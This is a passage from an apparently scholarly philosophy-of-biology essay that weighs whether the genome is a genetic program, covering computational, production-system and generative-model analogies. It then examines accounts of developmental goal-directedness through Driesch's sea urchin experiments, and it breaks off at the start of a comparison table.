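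Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, tried to make the idea precise. In the usual mathematical sense, a result is computable if some mechanical procedure leads to it from the starting conditions. Rosenberg pointed out that even a vitalist could accept that an embryo's development is computable in this sense, as long as the procedure could mention vital forces. He therefore added two conditions. The procedure must be decomposable, meaning that any step involving a cell's machinery breaks down into steps involving only molecules. It must also be fairly simple, so that a small stock of genes, proteins and rules for combining them accounts for the enormous variety of animal forms.

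Rosenberg's best evidence was the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. He reasoned that if switching on one gene can produce an eye, the eye must be computable, at least in principle. That doesn't follow, because what triggers a process need not explain it. Turning a key starts a car, but nobody could work out how the engine runs by studying the key. Rosenberg knew that the rest of the cell mattered and that biologists could not yet make an eye by mixing the right molecules in a test tube, but he answered that they would eventually describe the cell's structures in molecular terms too. They might begin with the egg and take the mother's contribution for granted, but he thought it would be a double standard to call an embryo computable and not its mother, who had once been an embryo herself.

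He left open whether the procedure would be simple. He wrote that if the 2,500 genes that may help make a fly's eye interacted according to 2<sup>2500</sup> different rules, the eye would not be computable for any practical purpose. The sea urchin model later supported the procedure's simplicity but gave less support to its decomposability, because the model needed the arrangement of the embryo's cells as an input.

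Even if an embryo is computable in Rosenberg's sense, it need not contain a program. Astronomers can compute an eclipse centuries ahead, but the moon doesn't contain a program. Rosenberg himself thought that appeals to programs had sometimes trivialized accounts of purpose, and he cited Mayr as an example. If a program needs a mind to run or interpret it, an explanation based on programs already assumes the purposefulness it was supposed to explain. If a program is only a mechanical procedure, far too many things have one. Even a gas, which nobody thinks has goals, could count as running a program that keeps its pressure, volume and temperature in the right relation.

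By 2005 Rosenberg was more favorable to the word "program". In a passage that Nicholson quotes, he compared the way genes program an embryo to the way a program enables a car factory's robots to weld. He added that this claim "requires no philosophical defense".

### A program that builds its own computer

Nicholson called the idea of a genetic program logically incoherent and considered this its most serious problem. An embryo's program is supposed to produce the organism, but the organism has to run the program, so the program needs its own output before it can produce any. The factory doesn't have this problem, because somebody built its welding robots before anyone switched them on.

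A defender can reply that the fertilized egg is already a working machine, with the molecules that copy DNA into RNA and make proteins, so the embryo doesn't need an adult turtle to read its DNA. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) write that proteins the egg inherits first read the genome, and the embryo then builds new machinery for reading it as its cells divide and specialize.

Programmers are used to something similar. A compiler is software that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can carry out. People often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use the old version to translate the new one. This works, though it sounds circular, because the old version already exists.

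So the genetic program is not incoherent. Nicholson anticipated attempts to avoid the paradox by no longer treating software and hardware as separate, and he objected that this would give up what makes computers distinctive. The reply from the egg keeps them separate, since at any moment the DNA and the machinery that reads it are different things. But it means the embryo's DNA did not produce the first machinery to read it, and the cloned fish with carp DNA and goldfish backbones suggest that this machinery can affect how the embryo develops.

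The mother's DNA needed such machinery too. In *The Organism as a System*, Nicholson describes three processes that each supply something the other two need. They could not have arisen one at a time without support, just as an arch cannot be built stone by stone without a scaffold. Builders remove the scaffold once the arch is complete, and Nicholson thinks the first cells probably arose with the help of chemical scaffolding that disappeared as cells evolved.

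He preferred Keller's developmental program, which belongs to the whole egg, but his other objection applies to it too. In his view, a program always gives the same output because the computer goes through the same steps in the same order. But embryos reach the same result even though the number, order and kind of molecular events differ between embryos. He borrowed an illustration from the philosopher John Dupré. If a friend agrees to buy a loaf of bread, the loaf will probably arrive. But if the friend has to follow instructions such as taking twelve paces north-west, raising a hand and turning a knob, almost anything unexpected will spoil the errand.

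Mayr had used the idea of a program to explain why development is reliable, but Nicholson argued that development is too reliable to be produced by a program. Nicholson's argument depends on whether all programs work like Dupré's list.

### The genome as something to consult

Denis Noble, an Oxford physiologist who began modeling the heartbeat on computers around 1960, preferred to call DNA a database that the organism draws on. In *Biophysics and systems biology*, he wrote that a genetic program must have its logic in the DNA, control which proteins the cell makes, and run in a determinate way. He thought that DNA fails all three conditions.

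Noble's demand for a determinate process is too strict, but he had better reasons for his other two demands. He pointed to alternative splicing and to the different cell types in one body. In both cases, something besides the DNA sequence helps determine which proteins a cell makes. He concluded that the only computer that could produce a living thing from a DNA sequence is another living thing.

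Noble's best example is the rhythm of the heart. Certain heart cells beat without a signal from outside. Channel proteins in their membranes let charged particles through, which changes the voltage across the membrane, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. The loop needs a whole cell, and he says no network of proteins inside the cell keeps the rhythm by itself. So there is no gene for the rhythm, although many genes affect it.

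Computer models reproduce this rhythm well enough for drug companies to use them. Noble rightly argued that this doesn't show that the heart runs a program, because the models represent what the heart does, including the effects of the cell's architecture, and not a separate set of instructions that the heart follows. An astronomer's equations similarly describe the moon's motion without being instructions that the moon follows.

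The comparison with a database works well for the parts of DNA that serve as templates for proteins, but less well for the rest. Noble himself described the genome as also containing a bank of switches, with regulatory genes making up about a tenth of human genes. A regulatory gene can determine which genes are used next, whereas a database record does not usually determine which record someone looks up next. Noble added that if biologists want to keep talking about a program, the program is the whole system. His account then has the same difficulty as Keller's program, which left nothing for the instructions to act on.

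### Whether a program needs a schedule

In 2014 the philosopher Ronald Planer argued that the genome cannot be a program because its instructions have no order. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that a gene and its control region resemble a conditional instruction to make a product if certain proteins are present. But a computer's processor takes its instructions from memory one after another. He wrote that a cell has to be understood as carrying out all its instructions at once, so its supposed program has no "beginning, middle, or end". Computers can also run several sequences of instructions at the same time, but each sequence still has an order.

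Calcott (2020), in *A Roomful of Robovacs*, answered that Planer and other critics had an old-fashioned kind of program in mind. A batch program, such as one that lists the prime numbers up to a hundred, takes some input, works through its steps and stops when it has an answer. Most programs that people now use are interactive. A word processor does very little until someone presses a key, and the user determines whether it checks the spelling before or after it changes the font. Its steps have no fixed order, and so no identifiable middle, but it is still a program.

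An embryo has no user inside it, so Calcott turned to the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its program contains responses to what the sensors detect, such as turning when the robot bumps into a chair, rather than a route around the house. Each turn leads the robot to another obstacle, so its path depends on both the program and the furniture. Calcott then imagined several of these robots in one room, where each is part of the surroundings that the others respond to. Engineers have built flying robots that keep formation this way, without a central controller. Each robot runs its own copy of a program that does not specify the formation.

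In Calcott's view, a developing animal is like a flock of these robots. Every cell has a copy of the same DNA, and each copy responds to signals mostly from other cells. Changing the program changes what the cells do together, so it makes sense to say the program controls features of development. But Calcott added that the program is not sufficient to compute the embryo, and that nobody could work out the body's form from the DNA alone.

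This is a good answer to Planer, and it also weakens Nicholson's second objection. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean the same room every day by a different path, so running a program does not always mean repeating the same steps. But the answer doesn't explain why embryos develop so reliably, because a system that responds to its surroundings can still fail. Calcott knew this from a robot that sometimes jammed on a sock.

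The comparison is less useful to Mayr. The robot's program need not contain a description of a clean floor, and its purpose is to clean because its designers wanted it to. Calcott describes the goal of the flying robots as a design goal. He replaces design with evolution when he turns to cells, but then the goal has to be identified from the program's history, which Mayr had called irrelevant. A robot vacuum cleaner also does not build itself, so the comparison leaves out the problem that Nicholson considered most serious.

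### Rules in no particular order

Capraru gave Planer a more exact answer in *Making sense of ‘genetic programs’*. Capraru thinks that the genome is a production system, which is a collection of if-then rules that share one memory. Whenever the contents of the memory match the "if" part of a rule, the system can carry out the "then" part, which may change the memory so that other rules match. The order in which the rules are listed makes no difference to the program. In some production systems, including the genome on Capraru's view, all the rules that match take effect at once. The logician Emil Post described production systems in 1943 for work on the foundations of mathematics, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used them to model human thought.

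Capraru's rules for the lac operon are more detailed than the simple switch. *E. coli* prefers glucose to lactose, so the operon becomes fully active only when glucose is scarce and lactose is present. For this to happen, a pair of molecules that forms when glucose runs low has to attach near the genes, and the repressor has to come off. The repressor can attach to one stretch of DNA, which blocks about 95 percent of the genes' activity, or to two at once, which bends the DNA into a loop and blocks more than 99.9 percent. So he writes some of his rules with probabilities, such as "if the repressor is attached here, block the genes 95 percent of the time". This partly answers Nicholson's objection that simple on-off rules misrepresent the randomness of gene activity.

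Capraru found that he could not locate all the program's rules in the DNA. One molecule of the sugar that forms from lactose makes the repressor let go of its second attachment point, and a second molecule makes it let go of the DNA entirely. Because these responses are properties of the repressor, a protein, he proposed renaming the "genetic program" the "biomolecular program". His proposal abandons Mayr's claim that the program is coded chiefly in DNA.

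It also makes programs rather too easy to find. One of Capraru's rules says that if the repressor is next to a molecule of this sugar, the two bind. A chemist could write a similar rule that if sodium is next to chlorine, the two react, and table salt would then be the output of a program. The lac operon differs from salt in that evolution might have linked the same sugar to different genes. This is John Maynard Smith's point about arbitrary signals, but the if-then form of the rules does not capture it.

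A toy network shows what rules without a schedule can do. Suppose three genes, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, are each either on (1) or off (0), and all of them change together at each step:

next *X* = NOT *Z*

next *Y* = *X*

next *Z* = *Y*

Gene *Z* turns *X* off, *X* turns *Y* on, and *Y* turns *Z* on. The order in which someone writes down the rules makes no difference. If only *X* is on at first, the network goes through six states and starts again:

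(1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) → (0,1,1) → (0,0,1) → (0,0,0) → (1,0,0)

If *X* and *Z* are both on at first, it alternates between two states:

(1,0,1) → (0,1,0) → (1,0,1)

The rules produce an orderly rhythm although none of them specifies a rhythm or which rule comes next. Planer could accept this, since he denied only that instructions without an order of execution make up a program. But if production systems count as programs, as Capraru argues, the lack of such an order is no reason to deny that the genome is one. Which rhythm occurs, however, depends on the starting state, which in an embryo comes from the egg.

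The network still has a hidden schedule, because the model updates all three genes at the same instant, as if by a clock, and cells have no such clock. The longer cycle does not depend on this timing, because only one gene is due to change in each of its six states. In the shorter cycle all three are always due to change together, and if any of them changes even slightly early, the network drops into the longer cycle and stays there. Without a clock, then, the starting state would soon stop affecting which cycle the network follows. Nicholson had reason to be wary of on-off models, since the shorter cycle exists only because the model unrealistically updates all the genes at once.

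### The genome as a generative model

Capraru also considered the philosopher Roger Sansom's 2011 suggestion that networks of genes work like artificial neural networks, which are sets of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Capraru rejected the comparison because he thought genes respond to logical combinations of proteins. Mitchell, a geneticist, and Cheney, a computer scientist, disagree. They regard the lac operon as unusual because its genes are either almost silent or extremely active. Most genes have many levels of activity, which fluctuate from moment to moment, so a network of weighted connections describes them better than a list of logical rules.

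Their own proposal is that the genome instantiates a generative model, meaning a system that can produce new examples of a kind of thing. They compare it with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. If the data are pictures of horses, the first half of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into a short list of numbers called latent variables. The second half, the decoder, turns those numbers back into a picture. Because the list is too short to record every pixel, the network has to learn what horses have in common. A latent variable need not correspond to anything as simple as the length of a leg, and a visible feature may depend on several latent variables.

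A variational autoencoder gives each latent variable a range of likely values instead of a single one. The decoder receives a value drawn at random from that range, so it produces slightly different horses from the same picture. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two quantities:

loss = reconstruction error + *D*(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *x* is the picture and *z* is the latent variables. The reconstruction error measures how badly the decoder's picture matches the original. *q*(*z*|*x*) is the range of values that the encoder assigns to this picture, *p*(*z*) is a standard range that is the same for all pictures, and *D* measures how far *q*(*z*|*x*) is from *p*(*z*). The *D* term prevents the encoder from giving every picture a range far from all the others. As a result, the decoder can produce a believable horse from values that match none of the original pictures.

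Mitchell and Cheney match each part of this machine to something in biology, and they acknowledge several differences.

| Part of the autoencoder | Counterpart in biology | Difference they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Evolution by natural selection | A new network has to learn from scratch, while each animal inherits the result of past evolution |
| Latent variables | The bases of DNA | The randomness comes from the molecules that do the decoding, and not from the latent variables |
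| Decoder | The cells of the embryo | The embryo builds its decoder as it develops, and changes which parts of the DNA are accessible |
| New picture | A new animal | Physics and chemistry do much of the work and need no encoding |

On Mitchell and Cheney's account, a DNA sequence directly encodes only how strongly different molecules stick to one another. How strongly a regulatory protein attaches near a gene acts like a weight in the network. Mutation and selection change these strengths over generations. They do not claim that the genome really is a variational autoencoder, and they say other generative models would have illustrated the same principles.

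Some of the comparison is helpful. The human genome has about three billion bases of four kinds, so recording it takes two bits per base, or about six billion bits. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, or about 5,000 for every bit, so the genome cannot list the position and type of every cell. Whatever it does contain must be highly compressed. The comparison also helps explain why most traits depend on many genes, each with a tiny effect, while most genes affect several traits. Combinations of genes might vary independently even where single genes do not, which would let breeders change one trait without changing the others. Similarly, people can alter the age of a face that a generative model produces without adding glasses, although both features depend on many of the same numbers.

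The proposal fits these facts about heredity, but they were already familiar, so they don't support it much. The comparison with training is also looser than it appears in the table. An autoencoder learns by comparing the horse it produces with the original picture. Evolution has no clear counterpart to this reconstruction error, because selection favors whichever turtles leave more offspring and doesn't compare them with a model turtle.

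### Preformation in the latent variables

Susan Oyama objected to every account in which an organism's form exists as information before the organism develops. Mitchell and Cheney call the genome a store of information about the organism's form, which sounds like the view she attacked. They may only have replaced the idea of a miniature organism with that of a list of numbers representing its form.

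The way an autoencoder works suggests a more favorable reading. Its latent variables do not contain a picture. The same numbers may produce a horse in one decoder and a face or a gray smear in another, so what they stand for depends on the decoder, much as Oyama held that a gene's effect depends on the state of the cell. Mitchell and Cheney state that the genome contains no direct information about the endpoint of development. They therefore reject the most preformationist part of Mayr's account, the idea that the program contains a blueprint of the goal.

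But if the numbers mean nothing without the decoder, calling the genome alone the generative model is misleading. In an autoencoder, the decoder's weights hold most of what the network has learned about horses in general, while the latent variables record what is particular to one picture. Mitchell and Cheney give DNA both roles. Its bases are the latent variables, and the strengths of attachment that the bases produce are the weights. That may be true to biology, where DNA also provides the templates for most of the machinery that reads it, but it is not much like an autoencoder, whose latent variables do not help to build the decoder.

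They nearly concede this at the end of the paper, where they say it might be better to regard the genome and the fertilized egg together as the generative model, with the genome as the compressed part. They credit developmental systems theory with the idea.

The remaining claim is that DNA has a distinctive role because it stores the results of past selection. This is plausible and resembles Maynard Smith's comparison of genes with a weather forecast. It is also compatible with most of what the critics said, since they rejected the idea that DNA contains a plan without denying that it has a history. In reply to them, the proposal explains how something can reliably affect an animal's form without describing it. But, as Griffiths had already replied to Maynard Smith, DNA is not the only place where the results of selection are stored.

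### Order from the whole embryo

Mitchell and Cheney think that the genome constrains development more than it drives it. The embryologist Paul Weiss (1898–1989) also thought in terms of constraints, but attributed them to the organism as a whole. *The Organism as a System*, Nicholson's study of Weiss, presents his view as an alternative to the genetic program. In this view, genes supply the boundary conditions within which development takes place, and the activity of the whole embryo constrains its parts.

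Weiss liked to show his students a chick embryo before and after it was ground up. The tube still held all the same molecules, including the DNA, but the grinding had destroyed their arrangement, and nobody could turn them back into an embryo. This is a good argument against the view that a list of molecules is enough to explain an embryo. It does not refute Wolpert or Rosenberg, because Wolpert's description of the egg included where its proteins and RNA are.

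Weiss's more important evidence concerned the paths of individual cells. An embryologist can predict which region of an early embryo will form the heart or the liver. But even in closely related embryos growing under the same conditions, the cells within that region may take quite different routes. Weiss compared this with a river delta, where we can predict that the water will reach the sea but not how the channels will branch.

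Weiss expressed the idea in a formula. If *v<sub>a</sub>*, *v<sub>b</sub>* and so on measure how much each part of a system varies, and *V<sub>S</sub>* measures how much the whole varies, then in a true system

*V<sub>S</sub>* ≪ *v<sub>a</sub>* + *v<sub>b</sub>* + … + *v<sub>n</sub>*

The symbol ≪ means "is much less than". Whether this indicates coordination depends on what one measures. For the combined size of two parts, the mathematics of variance gives

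*V<sub>S</sub>* = *v<sub>a</sub>* + *v<sub>b</sub>* + 2*c*

where *c*, the covariance, measures whether the parts vary together. Suppose that each part has a variance of 4. If they vary independently, *c* is 0 and the variance of the whole is 8, exactly the sum. If one part shrinks whenever the other grows by the same amount, *c* is −4 and the whole does not vary at all. A low value then means that the parts compensate for one another, which is what Weiss had in mind.

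A low value means much less when the whole is an average of its parts. If 100 parts vary independently with a variance of 1 each, their variances add up to 100, but the variance of their average is only 0.01, even though no part has responded to any other. Weiss and Nicholson both compare embryos with gases, whose pressure is steady although their molecules move at random. The comparison shows that a predictable whole doesn't need predictable parts, which counts against the idea that development must follow fixed instructions for every molecule. But a gas is steady largely because of averaging, which would not help a limb bud whose cells an experimenter had put back in the wrong places.

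Weiss complained that biologists credited molecules with "organizing" or "regulating" whatever they could not explain, and he said that one might as well explain a whirlpool by a special substance called a spinner. The same complaint applies to the claim that the whole organizes the parts, because "the system" is no more a mechanism than "the program" was. To explain why a scrambled limb bud still makes a leg, biologists have to find out which cells signal to which, and how those signals change what the cells do. Some of the answers will refer to stretches of DNA, though Weiss was right that not all of them will.

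He thought some processes in an organism are more fluid than others. Copying DNA and contracting a muscle involve fixed chains of molecular events. According to Nicholson, evolution tends to "freeze" activities that an organism repeats, as a stream gradually becomes confined to the bed it has carved. Weiss therefore wanted biologists to find out by experiment which processes follow a fixed sequence and which can reach the same end by many routes. Stripe formation in a fruit fly embryo, which has separate instructions for each stripe, may be close to the fixed end of this range, while the development of the scrambled limb bud is far from it.

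## Accounts of end-directedness that do without a program in the genome

Biologists could identify every signal that turns a scrambled limb bud into a leg and still disagree about whether the leg was the bud's goal. Mayr meant the genetic program to settle that question too. It had to supply a present cause, specify the goal, distinguish organisms from stones, and connect goals with natural selection. Anyone who rejects a program in the genome must find something else that does these four things, or argue that some of them are unnecessary.

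Hans Driesch's sea urchin experiments are a good test of the alternatives, because the embryonic cells he separated still developed into whole larvae, even though few of their ancestors can have faced such a separation.

### Half an embryo and a whole larva

In the 1880s some leading embryologists thought of the embryo as a mosaic in which each cell carries the makings of one part of the body. August Weismann held that dividing nuclei distribute different hereditary material to different cells. *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* reports that Driesch attended Weismann's lectures as a student. Wilhelm Roux seemed to confirm the mosaic view in 1888, when he killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle and the other cell formed half an embryo.

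Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells came apart, so no dead half stayed attached as it had in Roux's frog embryos. A separated cell at first divided as if it still had its neighbor. Then the open half-embryo closed into a ball and developed into a small but complete pluteus, the swimming larva. Roux objected that the shaking had injured the cells, and that cells need some way to heal after injury. But the Embryo Project Encyclopedia reports that Jesse McClendon repeated Driesch's result with frogs in 1910. Roux's surviving cells had probably formed half embryos because the dead cells were still attached.

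Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* describes another experiment, in which Driesch squeezed embryos between plates so that they divided in unusual directions. Nuclei ended up in different regions than they normally would, yet the larvae were normal. He concluded that a cell's position in the embryo roughly determines what it becomes.

Biologists now know some of the signals involved. The protein Nodal starts the process that gives the larva a ventral (front) and a dorsal (back) side. According to *MAPK and GSK3/ß-TRCP-mediated degradation of the maternal Ets domain transcriptional repressor Yan/Tel*, the *nodal* gene becomes active when the embryo has 32 to 64 cells, at first across most of the future outer layer. Nodal makes cells produce more Nodal, but also Lefty, an inhibitor that spreads farther. The active region then shrinks to one side, which becomes the ventral side.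 Embryos without Nodal never form the two sides, but researchers can restore both by injecting *nodal* RNA into a single cell.

*Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* tracks the same gene's activity in halved embryos. A half embryo starts as a flat sheet, curls into a cup and closes into a sphere. The gene is more active in some parts of the sheet than in others, but in the cup it is active almost everywhere. Four hours after the sphere has closed, the activity is again concentrated on one side, so the half embryo loses its ventral side and makes a new one.

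These signals may explain the two sides without explaining the proportions of the larva. In a simple model, an inhibitor that diffuses at rate *D* and breaks down at rate *k* reaches a typical distance of

*ℓ* = √(*D*/*k*),

which does not depend on the size of the embryo. A ball with half the volume has about 79 percent of the diameter (2<sup>−1/3</sup> ≈ 0.79), so the same signals could still divide it into two sides. But the regions would not shrink in step with the ball, and Driesch's larvae were well proportioned.

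### A program spread over the embryo

Mayr's idea of somatic programs is a way to keep the program but move it out of the genome. He suggested that each stage of an embryo is the program for the next. If so, the two-cell embryo is already a program for a larva.

Driesch's result rules out the simplest version of this idea, in which the program consists of the arrangement of the two cells, because separating them would have destroyed the program. A defender should say instead that each cell has enough of the program to rebuild the rest. For example, half of Calcott's flying robots might still form a smaller flock, because each has its own copy of the program.

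The egg is not uniform, however. When Sven Hörstadius cut unfertilized sea urchin eggs in half from top to bottom and made the halves develop, the two often differed, either as left and right halves or as ventral and dorsal halves. *The Maternal Maverick/GDF15-like TGF-β Ligand Panda Directs Dorsal-Ventral Axis Formation* identifies a likely reason. The mother supplies the egg with RNA for a protein called Panda, which restricts *nodal* and is more active on one side than on the other. This seems hard to reconcile with Driesch's experiment, in which each cell could make both sides. But each cell may inherit part of the gradient in Panda activity, and so a small difference between its own sides, which Nodal and Lefty then enlarge.

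The distributed program can therefore easily supply a present cause, but it is much less able to specify the goal, because a difference in Panda activity marks a side of the egg without describing a larva. In *Goal attributions in biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha suggests saving part of Mayr's view by replacing the program with an inner representation. A system could contain a state that represents the goal, compare it with its actual state, and change the actual state until the two match. A half embryo that worked this way would have a larva as its goal in a fairly literal sense.

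But nobody has found such a representation in the sea urchin. Its cells respond to the amounts of Nodal and Lefty around them, and do not compare the embryo with a stored representation of the larva. Okasha himself points out that it is more controversial to say that genes represent a body than that brains represent the world. A defender could still hope to find the comparison elsewhere in the embryo, perhaps in whatever gives the small larva its proportions, whereas Mayr's account gave researchers no such thing to look for.

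### Ends that selection favored

Selection-based accounts define the end of a trait as the effect for which natural selection favored it, and they need neither a program nor a representation. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the general pattern in the 1970s, when he proposed that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. For example, hearts exist now partly because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood.

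Sea urchin eggs have the features they have partly because earlier eggs with those features became larvae, so on this account the separated cell in Driesch's experiment still has a larva as its end. Making two larvae from one egg may not be an end. Selection may have favored embryos that could make up for damaged cells or unequal divisions, and the twins may be a by-product of that ability. Watching the twins grow would not show whether twinning itself was selected for.

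These accounts specify an end and exclude stones well, but they also assign functions to many things that have no goals. As Okasha remarks, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. The same is true of some processes. The knee jerk may well have a function, but Ernest Nagel denied that it is goal-directed. A heritable tendency to make a larva could be adaptive even if the slightest disturbance stopped development, so these accounts don't capture the ability to develop despite disturbance that impressed Driesch.

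Even where a behavior has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Wright's example was plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He thought the goal of this movement was to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the advantage is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that goals and functions can differ. The animals respond to light, while selection favors something correlated with it.

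A supporter can reply that selection was meant to explain only why organisms have such processes, and that how they work is a separate question. This is Mayr's own distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. It is a good reply as long as nobody uses the history of selection to explain how the half embryo rebuilt itself.

What counts as success is also disputed. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, discusses a goat that is born with two legs but survives. If evolutionary history sets the standard, the goat is defective because goats normally have four legs. On a more liberal view, any arrangement that keeps an animal alive is good enough, so the two-legged goat is on a par with four-legged ones. Driesch's small larvae raise a milder form of the same question, since they are whole but smaller than the size that selection has usually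 favored.

### The same end from different starts

Nagel wanted to identify goal-directed processes without knowing their history or what is inside them. In 1977 he described goal-directedness as a property a system has because of how its parts are organized, and he recognized it by two kinds of behavior. *Plasticity* means the system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. *Persistence* means it keeps to its course despite disturbances, because internal changes compensate for them. His example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps near 90 percent however much a person drinks or sweats.

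The sea urchin embryo fits this description about as well as anything does. A single cell from a two-cell or four-cell embryo can form a larva, and so could embryos whose nuclei Driesch had squeezed out of their usual positions. But this plasticity has limits. If an experimenter separates the top half of an eight-cell embryo from the bottom half, the top half usually forms only a hollow ball of cells. Goal-directedness of this kind is therefore relative to a range of disturbances, and the ones Driesch chose happened to fall within it.

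A marble in a bowl also reaches the same place from many starting points and returns there after a push. To exclude it, Nagel added a requirement that he called orthogonality, which he took from Gerd Sommerhoff. The parts that compensate for one another must be able to vary independently. In a simplified version of the blood example, the change in water content is

*change* = *d* + *r*,

where *d* is the disturbance, such as a drink of water, and *r* is the response of the kidneys. A damaged kidney can respond wrongly, so *d* does not determine *r* by a simple law of physics. It takes a working body to make *r* roughly equal to −*d*. For a marble close to the bottom of a bowl, the restoring force is

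*F* ≈ −*mgx*/*R*,

where *m* is its mass, *g* is the strength of gravity, *x* is its distance from the bottom and *R* is the bowl's radius of curvature. Once the marble is in a certain place, gravity and the shape of the bowl leave no other force for it to have.

The embryo seems to pass this test. According to *Maternal TGF-β ligand Panda breaks the radial symmetry*, embryos that make too much Nodal become ventral all over. The amount of Nodal can therefore be wrong for an embryo of a given size, and something has to keep amount and size in balance. But an experimenter could also put the marble in a steeper bowl, which would change *R* without changing *x*. Whether the parts vary independently depends on which changes we allow, so Okasha has reason to call the requirement "somewhat obscure".

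He raises two further objections. First, behavior often doesn't single out one goal. The embryo reaches the hollow-ball stage as reliably as it reaches the larva, and a larva that survives becomes an adult, so any of these stages could be its goal. Second, a process can have a goal that it never reaches, or that no longer exists, as when a salmon swims toward its home stream after the stream has dried up. Nagel's defenders can answer that what matters is what the system *would* do under other conditions. Okasha thinks that this answer makes a purely behavioral account much less appealing, and that it would be better to look inside the system, as Mayr did.

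Nagel argued against Mayr that we judge which processes are goal-directed by watching them, since nobody can see the program. Okasha replies that the way we recognize something need not be what makes it that thing. We recognize gold by its color, for example, but don't suppose that its color makes it gold. This reply defends the form of Mayr's account, but not his evidence for the hidden program. Nagel's criteria remain useful for deciding which processes need explaining, even if they do not explain them.

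### Guidance from a larger field

In 2012 the American biologist Daniel McShea proposed that plasticity and persistence have a common cause outside the goal-directed entity. The entity moves within a larger structure that guides it without determining every step. For example, a bacterium swims in a cloud of sugar that is denser toward the source. If it strays, it is still in the cloud, which can guide it back. The same explanation covers a torpedo that follows the sound of a ship. McShea and others later called the larger structure a field.

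Sea urchins provide a clear example on a small scale. Signals from surrounding tissue guide the cells that migrate through the embryo and build the larva's skeleton, and Nodal affects where the tissue makes these signals. *A deuterostome origin of the Spemann organiser* describes embryos in which Nodal was blocked and its receptor was then switched on in two opposite cells at the four-cell stage. The resulting larvae had two sets of ventral and dorsal structures and two skeletons. The number of skeletons therefore depended on the altered signals around the skeleton-building cells, rather than on a plan for one skeleton within those cells.

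The account is harder to apply to a half embryo as a whole, because Driesch cut the field in half when he divided the embryo. The surrounding seawater does not determine where the mouth forms, so the field must be inside the embryo and the guided entities must be its cells. But while the half embryo is still cup-shaped, *nodal* is active nearly everywhere in it, so it can hardly direct the cells. The cells themselves produce the one-sided pattern that later guides them.

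A defender can accept this, since a field may come from the things it guides, as a leaderless crowd can carry its members along. The field would still explain why an individual cell does what it does, but not why the cells reliably produce the right field after an experimenter has disturbed it. The latter is the part of Driesch's result that most needs explaining.

The marble is a problem for McShea's account too, because the bowl is larger than the marble and guides it. McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so he could say the marble has very little of it. He also applies his account to evolution by natural selection, in which a lineage moves through a larger environment, whereas Mayr and Pittendrigh both introduced their ideas of teleonomy partly to deny that evolution has goals. McShea's account separates organisms from stones less sharply than Mayr wanted, but someone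 who thinks Mayr drew the line in the wrong place may not mind.

### Parts that maintain the whole

The organizational account starts from the fact that an organism has to keep working to exist. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2022) presents this as the account's main advantage over the cybernetics of Wiener and his colleagues. The philosopher Hans Jonas had objected in the 1950s that a torpedo with feedback still has no needs, so its purpose belongs to the people who launched it. A sea urchin has needs because it will fall apart unless its own activity keeps it going.

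Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and others made this idea more exact by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process transforms matter or energy, like the flow of blood. A constraint channels a process while staying roughly the same over the time the process takes, like the wall of an artery. Constraints wear out, so something must maintain them. A set of constraints is *closed* if each one depends on at least one other and at least one other depends on it. The heart needs oxygen from the lungs, for example, and the lungs need blood from the heart. On this account, the goal of such a system is its own continued existence, and a part's function is what it contributes to that.

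This idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who described an organism as both cause and effect of itself but doubted that science could explain how. Thomas Teufel argues that the doubt was justified, because a whole must exist before it can affect its parts, and to be the cause of *itself* it must still be the same whole after those parts have changed. Cuciniello replies that the matter changes while the relations between the constraints remain. For example, an adult sea urchin replaces its molecules, but its gut still feeds the tissues that maintain it. She concludes that the account explains the goal-directedness of an organism that maintains a stable organization.

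She argues mainly that this is the teleology of physiology, but development changes the relations that were supposed to stay the same. A sea urchin larva is an extreme case, since the adult grows inside it as a small disc and most of the larval body disappears when the young urchin emerges. If the larva's goal is to maintain its present organization, it is strange that it helps build the adult that replaces it.

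Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings have answered this with a bolder version of the account, in which regulating parts can change the organization as well as protect it. They deny that development aims at an adult. They see a tadpole as an organism that maintains itself at every stage while regulating its own changes, not as an unfinished frog. They also argue that a fertilized egg first reproduces into many cells, and that development starts only when these cells have come together as one integrated organism.

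Their account would then imply, surprisingly, that Driesch separated two organisms instead of cutting one in half, because the two cells were not yet parts of a single organism. Each later gave rise to a group of cells that became a larva. The timing gives this some support, since *nodal* becomes active only after the embryo has dozens of cells. But the difference in Panda activity is already present in the egg, and calling the two cells separate organisms does not explain why the same cell forms half a larva if its neighbor is still there and a whole one if it is not.

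Other critics reject the claim that development has no direction. Laura Nuño de la Rosa argues that an early embryo is not yet the kind of integrated whole the account requires, and that development produces such a whole. Tiago Rama adds that what an organism needs at one stage doesn't explain why it moves on to the next. He wants a separate account of development, in which goals can lie in the future and need not be fixed.

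Bich and Skillings can say that regulation explains the transitions, but Cuciniello asks where the standards for the regulating parts come from. Supporters of the account sometimes answer that the parts evolved to work that way. In that case natural selection specifies the goal, and regulation only takes the place of the genetic program. She tentatively suggests that the self-maintaining whole may extend over generations, so that organisms help shape the goals their descendants inherit. This brings the organizational account close to that of Griffiths and Gray, who treat the larva as one phase of a repeating life cycle.

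### How the critique affects each account

The arguments against the genetic program apply directly only to Mayr's claim that the DNA of the egg contains the goal of development. The alternative accounts differ in how much they rely on the genome, and none of them fills all four of the program's roles.

| Account | Present cause | Specifies the larva as the goal | Excludes stones | Connects goals with selection | Effect of the critique |
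|---|---|---|---|---|---|
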